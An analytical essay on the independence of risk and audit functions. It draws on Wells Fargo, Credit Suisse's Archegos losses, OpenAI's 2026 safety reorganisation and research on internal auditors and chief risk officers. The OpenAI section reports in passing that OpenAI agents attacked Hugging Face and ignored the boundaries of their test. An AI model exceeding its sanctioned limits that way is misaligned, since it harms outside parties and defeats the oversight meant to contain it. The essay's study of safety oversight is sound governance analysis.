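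So the bank would want the embedded officer in January and the separate one in May. But the separate officer may still lose the argument, because the designers know the product far better than he does and can answer his objections with details he has no time to check.

### Arrangements in between

A bank can seat a risk officer with the mortgage team but have the chief risk officer hire, pay and promote her. She still learns early what the team is planning, and the head of mortgages no longer writes her review. But she will still be attached to compromises she helped make, and will still find it awkward to share an office with people whose launch she has stopped. The bank could move her to another unit every few years, but she would then have to learn a new business each time.

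Washington Mutual's dual reporting lines were a weaker version of this. A risk officer with two bosses will probably listen most to the one who decides her bonus.

Some banks have placed risk specialists between the business and the independent risk function, in what they call a 1.5 line of defence. *Risk management overhauls juggle speed and independence* reports that they did so because second-line teams often have to deal with the results of poor business decisions made months or years earlier. Banks that use the 1.5 line say it responds faster to risk, but supervisors are divided about it.

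When risk specialists sit inside a business unit, traders may stop thinking about risk because the specialists do it for them, and the independent risk function may check less because somebody has already looked. If the specialists in practice act as part of the business, the bank has less protection than you would expect from its organisation chart.

### Wells Fargo's group risk officer

The Community Bank, the retail division of the American bank Wells Fargo, set employees steep targets for selling accounts and credit cards. Under this pressure, some opened accounts that customers had not authorised. Wells Fargo's independent directors investigated with the help of a law firm, which conducted 100 interviews, and published the results as the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017).

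Carrie Tolstedt ran the division, and Claudia Russ Anderson was its group risk officer. According to the directors, both failed to report the problem outside the division and worked to stop others from reporting it. They kept the board from learning how many employees the bank had dismissed for sales violations. The directors learned the number, about 5,300, only when the bank settled with the authorities in September 2016.

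A risk officer inside the division was well placed to notice that something was wrong. People who want a bank account usually put money in it, but the share of new checking and savings accounts that received more than a trivial deposit fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. The share rose again after the bank began to focus more on sales practices in 2013, passing 95% by 2016.

The directors thought Tolstedt and Russ Anderson probably wanted the freedom to deal with the problem on their own terms, and were not trying to encourage misconduct. This is partly guesswork, because Tolstedt, on her lawyers' advice, declined to be interviewed. The directors also had an interest in showing that others had kept information from them. But if the directors were right, Russ Anderson could have thought she was protecting the bank while she withheld what its board needed to know.

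At Wells Fargo, often taken as proof that risk officers should not sit inside business units, the staff who sat outside them did badly too. The bank's directors found that its central risk, legal, personnel and audit departments showed "substantial deference" to business heads, whom the bank encouraged to run their units as if they owned them. These departments also handled misconduct cases one at a time, so they missed chances to work out how large the problem was.

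The board dismissed Russ Anderson for cause in February 2017 and sped up a plan to centralise the control functions. The OCC later brought charges against her and other former executives. In December 2022, an administrative judge at OFIA, the office that hears such cases for federal bank regulators, sent recommendations to the OCC, which makes the final decision on penalties (*In the Matter of Carrie Tolstedt*, 2022). The case also named the bank's former chief auditor and another senior auditor, neither of whom worked in the Community Bank.

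### Two risk teams and one client at Credit Suisse

The Swiss bank Credit Suisse had an embedded risk team and a separate one watching the same client, so we can compare how each failed. The client, Archegos, invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. Its default in March 2021 cost the bank about $5.5 billion. The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for a committee of the bank's directors, which published the *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021).

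Archegos mostly used swaps, contracts that let it gain or lose from share price movements without buying the shares. A client gives the bank a deposit, called margin, to cover losses the client might fail to pay. With a 20% margin, the bank is safe unless the shares fall by more than 20% before it can sell them. In 2019 Credit Suisse agreed to cut Archegos's standard margin on swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%. The margin on each swap was also fixed in dollars, so if $100 million of shares rose to $150 million, the bank still held only $7.5 million, or 5%.

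The embedded team, Prime Services Risk, belonged to the business that served hedge funds, and it set margins. The separate team, Credit Risk Management, set limits on how much the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted. Each knew things the other didn't, because the embedded team dealt directly and regularly with Archegos, while only the separate team could see confidential figures such as Archegos's total net assets and cash.

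When the head of the embedded team died unexpectedly in February 2020, the business replaced him with an executive who had handled sales to Archegos for several years. That July the bank estimated that it could lose $828 million on Archegos in a market crash, more than three times the limit of $250 million. The business asked to measure the risk against a milder scenario, a "Bad Week" instead of a "Severe Equity Crash". The separate team agreed, but the estimated loss was still nearly twice the limit.

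An analyst on the separate team told his supervisor that "a salesperson learning the role" was running the embedded team, and that everyone he trusted to "have a backbone" had left it. His supervisor agreed that the embedded team was not managing the risk properly. They followed up with the embedded team, which told them it was making progress.

More senior people on the separate team gave little support to colleagues who raised the alarm. That autumn the separate team itself argued for a temporary increase in one of the bank's limits, partly on the grounds that a "sudden" rise in margin might do "irreversible damage to the client relationship", a sales argument that its staff were supposed to resist. In early 2021 the team lowered Archegos's credit rating and at the same time doubled the limit Archegos had been exceeding, from $250 million to $500 million.

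In February 2021, software engineers told the head of the embedded team that Archegos would owe another $3 billion if its swaps followed the margin rules that already applied to its other account at the bank. The investigators saw no evidence that he gave this figure to the separate team. He had an analyst write looser rules, which would have required about $1.3 billion. The separate team had suggested asking for $1 billion that month, and the business rejected even that as "pretty much asking them to move their business". Archegos eventually posted $500 million.

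The $3 billion would have covered more than half of Credit Suisse's eventual loss if Archegos had paid it, and the bank would have had much less to lose if Archegos had taken its business elsewhere. Instead, the bank paid $2.4 billion back to Archegos between 11 and 19 March with the approval of both risk teams, and Archegos defaulted a week later.

Bloomberg reported that Credit Suisse removed nine executives, punished 23 people in all and recovered about $70 million in pay. Former executives have pointed to gaps in the bank's report, mainly over who was accountable. But according to *Archegos revisited*, British and American regulators found in 2023 that the bank's prime services and risk staff in New York were responsible for managing the Archegos trades. The regulators therefore did not blame the business alone either.

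The embedded team failed by taking the client's side, as critics of embedding would expect. The separate team's failure is more instructive, because that team had independence, a good analyst and a limit that Archegos was plainly breaking. But breaking the limit had no automatic consequence, so to get more margin the team had to persuade the business to ask for it, and the business could always reply that it was talking to the client. Both teams were also short of experienced people, and each analyst had more and more clients to watch, so where the teams sat in the organisation explains only part of what went wrong.

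### OpenAI's reorganisation

Wells Fargo responded to its scandal by moving control staff further from the business, whereas OpenAI moved its safety staff closer to the people who develop its models in 2026.

In July, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told employees that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, Zeff reported in Wired. Glaese had been head of alignment (making models behave as people intend) and became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

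In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which handled catastrophic risks, and divided the work by subject among existing teams. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, its head of safety. Engadget apologised for repeating the claim in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW added OpenAI's denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

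In both accounts, Scandinaro no longer heads Preparedness, and different senior people now lead the work on different dangers. The accounts differ on whether a Preparedness team still exists. It is also unclear how close those leaders are to the business. TNW describes them as working inside the teams that ship the product, which would be full embedding. OpenAI's statement that they all report to the head of safety suggests a smaller change within the safety organisation.

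The July change, which nobody disputes, probably matters more for independence. When researchers want to release a model and safety staff want to wait, the decision can now fall to Glaese, who is responsible for both groups. Given her background, she may side with the safety staff more often than most research leaders would. But if she also helps decide how OpenAI trains its models, she fails the X-FAB test.

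### The case for integrating safety

OpenAI's reasons are the same as the bank's for wanting an embedded officer in January. Chen wrote in his memo that the company was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told Wired that the change would give safety staff an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also argued for "deeper integration" of research, safety and security with model development, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

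This argument is stronger for AI than for mortgages. A bank can start asking for tax returns on a finished mortgage product, at some expense. But if a model has learned something dangerous in training, its developers may have to train it again or rely on filters around it. Safety staff also need to work with the model itself, often with help from the people who built it, while a separate risk officer can learn most of what he needs from a loan officer's file.

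TNW adds that a central safety team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. It also notes that OpenAI slowed down its next model in early August, after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. So the new structure did not prevent OpenAI from holding a model back. But the slowdown came only weeks after the reorganisation, and OpenAI has not said who made the decision, so tests and procedures left over from the old structure may have led to it.

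Dividing the work by subject also has a drawback, because some dangers span more than one. The OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that summer were skilled at hacking and ignored the boundaries of their test. A cybersecurity team might measure the skill and an alignment team the willingness to break rules, and each might find what it measured tolerable. Credit Suisse had this problem when one team knew Archegos's trades and another knew its finances. OpenAI's subject leaders at least share a boss who can put their findings together.

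The changes also caused some disruption. Calcalist relays a Financial Times source who described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among staff, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a Wired report that the reorganisation of the alignment teams was messy. One anonymous employee's impression is weak evidence, and almost any reorganisation upsets people. But staff who don't yet know who their boss is may also not know who to warn about a problem.

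OpenAI still has bodies separate from the teams doing the work. In 2025 it told the newsletter Obsolete that it had brought all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group. That group still existed in October 2026, when Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed an open letter to it and to the board's Safety and Security Committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. So the company may have moved its testers closer to research without changing who reviews their results, but the testers who supply both bodies with information now work for the head of research and safety.

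In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot that combines closeness and independence in another way. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will examine its models and safeguards from a secure environment on its premises. The rules cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. The assessors get some of the access an employee has, but no OpenAI manager decides their promotions. However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the access looked much narrower than the "employee level" Sam Altman had promised. The narrower the access, the more the assessors resemble risk staff who sit outside a business unit and see less of its work.

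### Which tasks need distance

A company can place some risk staff inside business units and others apart from them. Embedded staff are the right people to find design flaws, build safeguards and test a model during training, because these tasks depend on early knowledge and the builders' cooperation. If an embedded tester judges a safeguard too generously during development, someone else can still correct the error before release.

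A mistake in the final decision to release a model is hard to correct, especially if the company lets anyone download the model. The person who makes that decision should not have built the model or its safeguards, and should not report to someone who did. The same applies to anyone who sets the limits a model must meet, grants exceptions or changes the test. The Credit Suisse business could reasonably propose a milder scenario, but the separate risk team should have refused to switch to it while Archegos was breaking the limit under the old one.

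Someone who decides on a release from outside the business unit can still learn about problems early. Like the second officer suggested for Anthropic, they can get test results as soon as the testers' own managers do, starting months before the planned release date. They would then know that a model was doing badly on a test while the developers could still change how they trained it.

The separate decision-maker also needs a rule for what happens when nobody decides. At Credit Suisse, trading continued unless somebody stopped it, so Archegos could keep trading while it ignored the bank's written proposal for higher margins and cancelled three calls about it at the last minute. On 12 March the bank renewed $13 billion of Archegos's positions for another two years, apparently by mistake. If the bank had required the separate team's consent for every new trade while Archegos was over its limit,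 Archegos would have had a reason to discuss the margins.

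## Does internal audit lose objectivity when it trains future managers?

At HBOS, Jo Dawson came to the top risk job from sales, oversaw an area she used to run, and moved to a bigger job after about a year. Many companies deliberately staff internal audit this way, putting promising employees in the department for a few years and then promoting them into management. Researchers call this using internal audit as a management training ground.

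The more common version is to hire graduates into audit and move them into management after two or three years, according to the president of the IIA's Italian branch in the IIA's *Internal Audit Around the World*. Other companies send existing employees to audit for a while and then bring them back. Some even rotate the head of audit. In an IIA survey (2014), 42% of North American heads of audit had come straight from a job outside internal audit, though some of them may have stayed in audit for good.

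More than half of companies with an audit department use it to train future managers, according to *The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function as a Management Training Ground* (Messier, Reynolds and colleagues, 2011). However, estimates range from 23% to 65% in the surveys cited by *Can Using the Internal Audit Function as a Training Ground for Management* (Eller, 2014).

### Future bosses and earlier work

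A hypothetical graduate is 18 months into a two-year rotation in a bank's audit department. She is auditing the credit card division, where she hopes to work next. The files look fine, but one customer's letter suggests that an old computer system has been miscalculating late fees. Testing the system would take all four days she has left to write her report.

If she runs the test, she may find that the bank overcharged 40,000 customers by £25 each. The head of cards would then have to repay £1 million and explain it to the board, a few months before deciding whether to hire her. If she skips the test, her report will still be accurate, but nobody will learn of any overcharging.

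She could ask the head of audit for more time. But he ran card operations until 14 months ago and decided to keep the old system, so he has his own reasons to think the test unnecessary.

The graduate may soon work for the people she is auditing, and this conflict of interest gets worse as the end of her rotation approaches. Her boss has a different conflict because he is supervising a review of his own earlier decision, but it should fade as other people change the system he left behind.

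The IIA presumes that auditors are biased when they assess an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. For this auditor, that period ended two months ago. The IIA also tells auditors to refrain from assessing activities they used to be responsible for, with no time limit, but anyone who objects to him now has to argue that he is biased.

Richard Chambers, then president of the IIA, was most worried about heads of audit who know they will return to the business. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks, and potential rewards, of rotating chief audit executives* (2018), he described them as "fully dependent upon the people they audit for their next assignment". Many come from the finance department for three to five years and then go back to it, according to FM magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence* (2013). It also reports a survey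 in which 37% of 554 North American audit managers said their head of audit reported administratively to the chief financial officer. A head of audit on rotation from finance could therefore report to the same person before, during and after the rotation.

Managers put pressure on auditors. FM magazine's *“Pervasive” pressure challenges internal audit’s objectivity* (2015) reported that more than half of the North American heads of audit in a survey of 494 said they had been told at least once to omit or change an important finding. A head of audit who needs a job from the manager applying the pressure has one more reason to agree.

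Ambition can also make an auditor too harsh. Bonnie Hancock, who runs a risk management centre at North Carolina State University, told the Journal of Accountancy that a new head of audit may exaggerate a minor problem to impress the audit committee. She had seen this more often than she had seen heads of audit lose interest near the end of a rotation.

### Experiments on auditors who expect promotion

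In *Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised*, Rose, Rose and Norman (2013) gave 74 internal auditors a case in which management wanted to use an aggressive method of recording revenue. Auditors who expected to move into senior management were more likely to side with management.

Eller tested whether the same expectation would discourage auditors from reporting fraud. Participants read about a senior auditor who finds that the finance chief has probably been inflating profit by recording ordinary expenses as long-term assets. Nobody else has noticed for three years. Some participants read that the auditor was about to move into senior management, and others that he planned to stay in audit. Eller then asked how likely the auditor was to tell the head of audit.

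The 156 participants whose answers Eller analysed estimated, on average, a 90% chance that the career auditor would report the fraud and a 78% chance that the future manager would. The expected chance of silence was therefore more than twice as high for the future manager, at 22% compared with 10%. Whether the fraud was 1% or 30% of profit made no significant difference.

Eller asked about a fictional colleague because people tend to flatter themselves when they predict their own behaviour. His result therefore measures what auditors expect of each other. The respondents were well placed to judge, since almost half were heads of audit and 78% worked at organisations where auditors had moved into management. But only 5.5% of the auditors he contacted took part, and those who did may not be typical.

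There are two explanations for these results. An auditor may know that a finding is serious but decide that reporting it would hurt her career too much. Or the hope of promotion may bias her judgement without her noticing, so that she thinks the finding is too weak to report. According to Eller, Koonce (2013) pointed out in *Discussion of 'Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised'* that Rose and colleagues' result fits both. The threat of punishment might deter the first auditor but would have little effect on the second, who doesn't think she is hiding anything.

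Eller's evidence slightly favours the first explanation. Participants rated the auditor's personal duty to report at more than 6.9 out of 7, whether or not he was about to be promoted, so they did not think promotion excused him. But someone can be sure that auditors must report fraud and still persuade herself that a particular set of accounts is probably just untidy rather than fraudulent.

*An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground and Reporting Lines* (Hoos, Messier and colleagues, 2018) examines career prospects and reporting lines together. In the experiment, 79 experienced auditors from the gaming industry assessed a case in which management and the audit committee disagreed about a major investment. When the company did not use audit as a training ground, their risk assessments were much the same whoever received them. When it did, auditors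 who reported to senior management gave risk assessments closer to what management wanted. A reporting line may therefore matter most when auditors report to someone who can offer them a career.

Using internal audit as a training ground for managers also led auditors to recommend the investment more favourably. Unexpectedly, they recommended it more favourably to the audit committee than to management, even though management wanted the investment. Similarly, auditors in the earlier experiment gave the committee lower fraud ratings.

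One later experiment found no such effect. Chacko (2020), in *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*, recruited experienced auditors in the United States and India and expected career auditors to be more cautious than those training for management. The two groups' assessments of fraud risk and control risk did not differ significantly, whether they reported to the audit committee's chair or to the chief financial officer. The effect may depend on the task, or the experiment may have failed to detect it. Chacko's study and Eller's are both doctoral dissertations, so there is no obvious reason to prefer either.

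On balance, the experiments suggest that expecting promotion makes auditors somewhat more agreeable to management. None of them put a real promotion or career at stake, so the effect at work could be larger or smaller.

### Fees and accounts at real companies

Messier and colleagues found that external auditors charge higher fees to companies that use internal audit as a training ground for managers. To find out why, they ran an experiment in which external auditors judged internal auditors in such departments to be less objective but no less competent. An American auditing standard, which the IIA discusses in a commentary, requires external auditors to assess both qualities when they consider using internal auditors' work. Doubts about objectivity can therefore raise the fee.

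Like the studies of bonuses and external auditors, this evidence concerns only the internal auditors' reputation. Christ, Masli and colleagues (2015), in *Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality*, came closer to measuring actual harm. They interviewed 11 heads of audit and two audit committee chairmen about how rotation affects a company's accounts, then tested the interviewees' claims on company data. Companies that rotated their internal auditors had significantly lower financial reporting quality than companies that didn't.

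High turnover could also make an audit department miss errors, even if all its auditors were perfectly objective. Suppose auditors join at a steady rate and each stay for two years. The average auditor has then been there for one year. If the department audits each division every three years, no auditor sees the same division twice, so nobody remembers which problems its managers promised to fix last time.

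Christ and colleagues also found that some controls reduced the harm, including consistent leadership or supervision of the audit department, oversight by the audit committee, and oversight and direction by management. The last is surprising because independence rules try to limit management's direction of auditors. It would make sense if part of the problem is inexperience, since a good manager can show a new auditor what to look for. Such direction would help much less if the manager had something to hide.

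The company data can't show how much of the harm comes from rotation. A company that treats audit as a stage in management training may care less about audit, and ending the rotation might not improve its accounts.

### What companies gain from rotation

Companies have good reasons to accept some loss of objectivity. Working in audit teaches future managers how different departments work and what good controls look like, and it gives the company a chance to assess them. Eller cites an experiment by Burton and colleagues in which experienced candidates found audit more attractive when it could lead to a management job. A company that offered only a career in audit might get auditors who are more independent but worse at finding problems.

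Recruiting a head of audit from the business has similar advantages. An accountant at Grant Thornton told the Journal of Accountancy that such a person often has credibility across the company and knows what being audited is like. One of his clients, a manufacturer with more than $16 billion in annual revenue, gave the job to a business unit leader with no audit experience, who he said had done "quite well" after four or five years. This is one adviser's opinion of a client, but it suggests the arrangement can work.

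The best evidence of a benefit comes from *The Value to Management of Using the Internal Audit Function* (Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues, 2018). In its survey, 355 heads of audit thought senior managers were more likely to act on recommendations from auditors whose department trained future managers. Two experiments, one with 147 executives and one with 47 people recruited online, confirmed this, mainly because managers thought these auditors had more natural ability.

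Getting managers to act on more of an auditor's recommendations is a real advantage, because an audit has little value if nobody acts on it. But managers may also accept a future manager's advice more readily because she has left out the most unwelcome parts. Suppose a career auditor makes ten recommendations and managers adopt five. A future manager leaves out the two most unwelcome, and managers adopt six of her eight. More of her advice takes effect, but the company may have lost the two recommendations it most needed.

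The IIA's study of auditors around the world adds that former auditors can become "ambassadors" for internal control in the departments they join. This is plausible, and the experiments would have missed it because the benefit would appear years later in another department. Former auditors also know which files auditors seldom open, although most probably won't misuse that knowledge.

### Keeping the benefits

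The most useful safeguard is probably a head of audit who does not rotate, supported by a core of career auditors. Christ and colleagues' finding about consistent leadership supports this. In the credit card example, a career supervisor reading the graduate's notes would see the customer's letter and could ask why the graduate hadn't tested the system. The supervisor would not want a job in cards and had no part in keeping the old system.

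Permanent audit staff can lose objectivity too. IIA-Australia's *Chief Audit Executive Tenure* (2025) warns that a head of audit who stays for a long time can lose independence. The Basel Committee's *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026) says that repeating the same tasks may weaken an auditor's critical judgement, and recommends rotating auditors within the department. A bank can therefore reduce this risk by moving career auditors between card and mortgage audits, without offering them management jobs in those businesses.

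The Basel Committee also allows banks to move staff between audit and other departments under a written policy. Auditors who join from elsewhere in the bank should wait for a "sufficiently long" cooling-off period before auditing their old work, but the Committee does not say how long. Like the IIA's 12-month period, this one concerns an auditor's previous job.

The IIA's general rules on conflicts of interest could also cover an auditor's next job, because they include relationships that could lead to "undue financial or other personal gain". An auditor who becomes aware of a possible conflict has to disclose it. The head of audit can then move her to another audit, reschedule the work, narrow its scope or give it to an outside firm. The weakness is that she has to admit which job she wants, perhaps before she has told the division concerned.

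A bank that trains future managers in internal audit could reduce the threat to their objectivity by deciding halfway through each trainee's rotation which division she will join. If she is going to mortgages, for example, the bank would keep her off mortgage audits from then on. Until the decision is made, any head of division could become her boss, so she has a reason to go easy on all of them. Afterwards, she has less to gain by going easy on the heads of other divisions. She might still hesitate to accuse the finance chief or the chief executive, who will have power over her wherever she goes.

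This does not work for a head of audit, who is responsible for auditing every division. The Journal of Accountancy's experts therefore advise companies not to give a rotating head an end date or guarantee the next job. In FM magazine, the IIA suggested that the rotation last at least five years and that its terms discourage the head from returning to the same part of the company. It also wanted the audit committee to help choose and evaluate the head, and to look closely at audits of the department the head came from and expects to return to.

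Letting the committee control promotions as well, so that auditors don't have to please managers, may not make auditors more objective. According to Hoos and colleagues, Rose and colleagues tested a similar arrangement and found that giving the board more control over auditors' promotion to senior management made the auditors even less objective. They may have assumed that directors also prefer candidates who support management.

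This was a single experiment with 74 people, and it does not contradict Christ and colleagues' finding that committee oversight helps. A committee can supervise auditors' work without choosing which of them to promote. For example, it could ask the head of audit for a list of the tests that auditors considered and dropped, starting with the divisions that trainees are about to join.

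## Do banks with stronger, more independent risk functions fare better?

If independence protects banks, those whose risk officers had more standing before the 2007–2008 crisis should have come through it better. Researchers have tested this by comparing many American banks, since the stories of a few failed ones cannot show it. They relied on what the banks disclosed about their risk functions in annual reports and other public filings.

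*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013), the best-known comparison, found that banks with stronger risk functions before the crisis had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during it. The sample was the 72 publicly listed companies among the 100 largest American bank holding companies (companies that own banks) at the end of 2007. The July 2010 draft covered 74, a number that other papers sometimes repeat.

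### Six measures of standing

Ellul and Yerramilli combined six facts about each bank, for each year from 1994 to 2009, into a risk management index:

- whether the bank had a CRO, or someone in an equivalent job, responsible for risk across the whole company
- whether the CRO was an executive officer
- whether the CRO was among the five highest-paid executives
- the CRO's pay, excluding stock and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay
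- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the banks that year

The weights on these facts come from principal component analysis, which gives more weight to facts that tend to occur together. This avoids guessing which facts matter most, but the weights don't measure how much each fact contributes to a bank's safety.

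The pay ratio is the least reliable part. Companies must publish pay only for their five highest-paid executives, and the CRO was one of them in 21% of the yearly observations. For a CRO outside the top five, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed a ratio one percentage point below that of the fifth-highest earner. For a bank with no CRO, they used the finance chief's pay where they could. A bank without a CRO could therefore score higher on this component than one with a modestly paid CRO. They argue that such errors make a link with risk harder to find, and they report stronger results when they score banks without a CRO as zero.

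The index also measures a CRO's standing better than their independence. It does not cover who sets the CRO's pay, who can dismiss them or whom they report to. At some smaller banks it counts a chief lending officer as the CRO, although that person may be responsible for the loans that a risk officer should challenge.

### What happened to the high scorers

To study the crisis, Ellul and Yerramilli used each bank's average score for 2005 and 2006. JPMorgan Chase scored 1.18, Citigroup 0.48 and Corus Bankshares, the lowest, 0.14. Their main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days, or about 13 days a year. They estimate that, if the banks were otherwise alike, JPMorgan's higher score would make its average fall on those days about two percentage points smaller than Citigroup's.

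A more typical difference is one standard deviation, about 0.28 points, which is roughly the gap between SunTrust and Bank of America. A bank that scored this much higher had about 11% less tail risk in the crisis. Its annual share return was about nine percentage points better, and its bad loans were lower by about half a percent of its assets. Its return on assets was about half a percentage point higher, which amounts to 89% because the average bank was earning so little.

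The link with mortgage exposure is much weaker. The 2010 draft reported that high-scoring banks held fewer private-label mortgage securities (bundles of home loans without a guarantee from a government-sponsored company). In the final version, this link shrank by 60% and lost statistical significance once the model accounted for the largest banks' disproportionately large holdings. The index therefore doesn't show that strong risk functions kept banks away from the securities at the centre of the crisis.

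It is also unclear which part of the index matters. In the paper's internet appendix, higher profits in the crisis were linked mainly to the CRO's relative pay, while fewer bad loans, lower tail risk and better share returns were linked mainly to an experienced and active risk committee. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, however, only the CRO's pay was linked to tail risk. When Ellul and Yerramilli added ten investment banks and other financial companies, including Lehman, the crisis results for tail risk and share returns held, but the link with profits disappeared.

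Wells Fargo had the highest score, 1.27. Its head office had a CRO with standing, but sales misconduct was already under way in its retail division. The index couldn't reflect this because it has no measure of embedded risk officers or how much they tell anyone outside their division.

In ordinary years, banks with high scores were somewhat more profitable, but their shares did not perform significantly better. A chief executive paid in stock may therefore gain little from a strong risk function until a crisis, and may have sold the shares by then.

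### Reporting lines and loan defaults

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, looked at independence more directly. They compared share returns at 372 American banks from July 2007 to December 2008. The CRO sat on the executive board at 49 of these banks, but having the CRO on the board had no significant link with returns.

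Details of reporting lines were available for only 85 banks, mostly the larger ones. After adjusting for size, capital and other differences, returns were 24 percentage points higher at banks whose CRO reported to the board, and 28 points lower at banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive, than at banks where no CRO reported to either. These differences are huge, given that the average bank in this sample lost 26%.

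These results come from very few banks. Seven CROs reported to the board and six to the chief executive. If one of those six banks had lost 30% instead of 90%, the group's average return would have been ten points higher. The study also has no separate category for CROs who report to both the board and the chief executive, as the Federal Reserve now requires at large banks.

Another of its results is a reason for caution. Having a dedicated risk committee lowered a bank's return by 31 points, while each meeting the committee held per year raised it by about five. If these estimates are right, a committee had to meet seven times a year to be better than no committee, and the average one met about four times. A committee that rarely meets may do harm because the other directors assume it is watching the risks. But it is at least as likely that the roughly 20 banks with committees were too few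 for a reliable estimate.

Aebi and colleagues also found that, across all 372 banks, those with more former bank and insurance executives on the board did worse. By contrast, a bank scores higher on Ellul and Yerramilli's index if its risk committee includes a director with financial experience. Experienced directors may help when their task is to check risks but otherwise encourage a bank to take more of them, though neither study tested this.

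Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Financial regulation and securitization*, studied defaults on subprime mortgages instead of share prices. As Ellul and Yerramilli summarise it, mortgages were less likely to default if they came from a lender whose risk manager received a larger share of the top five executives' pay. Defaults reflect a risk manager's work more directly than share prices do, because he can refuse a bad loan but can't prevent a market panic. However, his share also rises if the lender pays its other executives less, so some of these lenders may have made better loans because their executives had smaller bonuses to chase.

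### Does the risk function make the bank safer?

All of these results are hard to interpret because banks choose their own risk functions. A cautious bank may hire a respected CRO but would have made equally safe loans without one, so the comparisons would exaggerate the effect of risk functions. They could also understate it, because a bank that trades a lot of derivatives may hire a strong CRO precisely because it needs one.

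Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of both. Scores were higher at banks with less capital, more derivatives trading and chief executives whose pay rewarded risk, as if these banks were compensating for the extra risk. But banks that match their controls to their risks should also strengthen those controls after a bad shock. The banks with the most tail risk in the 1998 Russian financial crisis did not raise their scores any more than other banks did afterwards, and their scores were lower over the following decade, which looks more like a lasting difference in attitude.

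To deal with such differences, Ellul and Yerramilli used fixed effects, which compare each bank with itself in other years. If a bank was equally cautious from 1995 to 2010, its caution cannot explain why it was safer in the years when its score was higher. They also used lagged scores, comparing each year's tail risk with the previous year's score, so a bank that appoints a CRO because its shares have just crashed can't create a false link between the appointment and that crash.

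Neither method accounts for a change in a bank's appetite for risk. Suppose a new chief executive arrives in 2001 and wants a safer bank. She promotes the CRO that year and sells the riskiest loans the next. The bank's score rises in 2001 and its tail risk falls in 2002, as if the CRO had caused the improvement, but the chief executive would have sold the loans even without promoting the CRO.

With fixed effects, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 13% less tail risk the following year. This result is fragile. Ellul and Yerramilli recalculated the index's weights every year, so a bank's score could change because other banks had reorganised. When they kept the weights constant, the estimated effect halved and was no longer statistically significant. The same happened when they added a seventh component, which measured whether the main management risk committee reported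 directly to the board. The CRO's relative pay was also not statistically significant on its own.

One reason may be that each bank's score changed so little over time. The bank's identity, the year and some basic financial facts together explained 95% of the variation in the index. The fixed-effects estimate of the benefit of a stronger risk function was therefore based on only the remaining 5%.

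Ellul and Yerramilli also tried to separate the effect of a bank's risk function from that of its appetite for risk. They predicted each bank's score from the average rise in scores between 1998 and 2000 at other banks of similar size. If a bank strengthened its risk function mainly because its peers did, its own caution is less likely to explain its lower risk. The predicted scores were still associated with lower tail risk, but only at the weakest conventional level of significance. The method also assumes that the rise in peers' scores was related to a bank's tail risk only through the bank's own risk function. That may not hold, because a 1999 law had just allowed banks into new businesses, and banks of similar size may have responded in similar ways.

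A further test, which also accounted for each bank's past tail risk, gave an effect more than four times as large. This result is less convincing than it looks because the check on its validity returned a perfect score of 1.000, which statisticians usually treat as a warning that the model has too many variables for the check to detect a problem. Ellul and Yerramilli's earlier draft, from January 2010, estimated risk and risk controls jointly, and the effect became smaller.

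Aebi and colleagues say their data offer no valid way to isolate the effect. They measured reporting lines in 2006, so the crisis can't have caused those arrangements. Their result also held after they adjusted for how badly each bank had done in 1998, which removes some of the lasting differences between banks. But seven banks that let the CRO report to the board may have had unusually attentive boards in other ways.

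There is fairly good evidence that banks whose risk functions had more standing did better in the crisis, but much less that promoting the CRO would have made any particular bank safer.

Newer data may not help much, because banks' formal risk structures have become more alike. In 1994, 40% of the banks in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a CRO, and by 2008 all of them did. The CRO's reporting line at Silicon Valley Bank would have put the bank in Aebi and colleagues' better-performing group, even though the directors hardly used that line.

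### When the power to say no changes nothing

Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009) used a mathematical model in *Financial Risk Management* to work out when an independent risk manager fails to change what traders do. In the model, a trader chooses between two trades that have the same average value, but one is riskier. Each succeeds in one state of the market and loses money in the other. She gets a bigger bonus if she chooses the riskier trade and it succeeds, and nothing if the trade she chooses fails.

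The trader and the risk manager see the same evidence about which trade will succeed, and then she chooses one. He learns the cost of the capital it would use up only after she has chosen. He approves the trade if his expected reward from it is greater than that cost, and otherwise blocks it.

The danger is that she picks the riskier trade even when the evidence favours the safer one. She will pick the safer trade only if:

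*chance it succeeds × chance he approves it × her bonus from it*

is greater than the same product for the riskier trade. The risk manager can influence her without blocking anything, because she avoids trades that she expects him to refuse.

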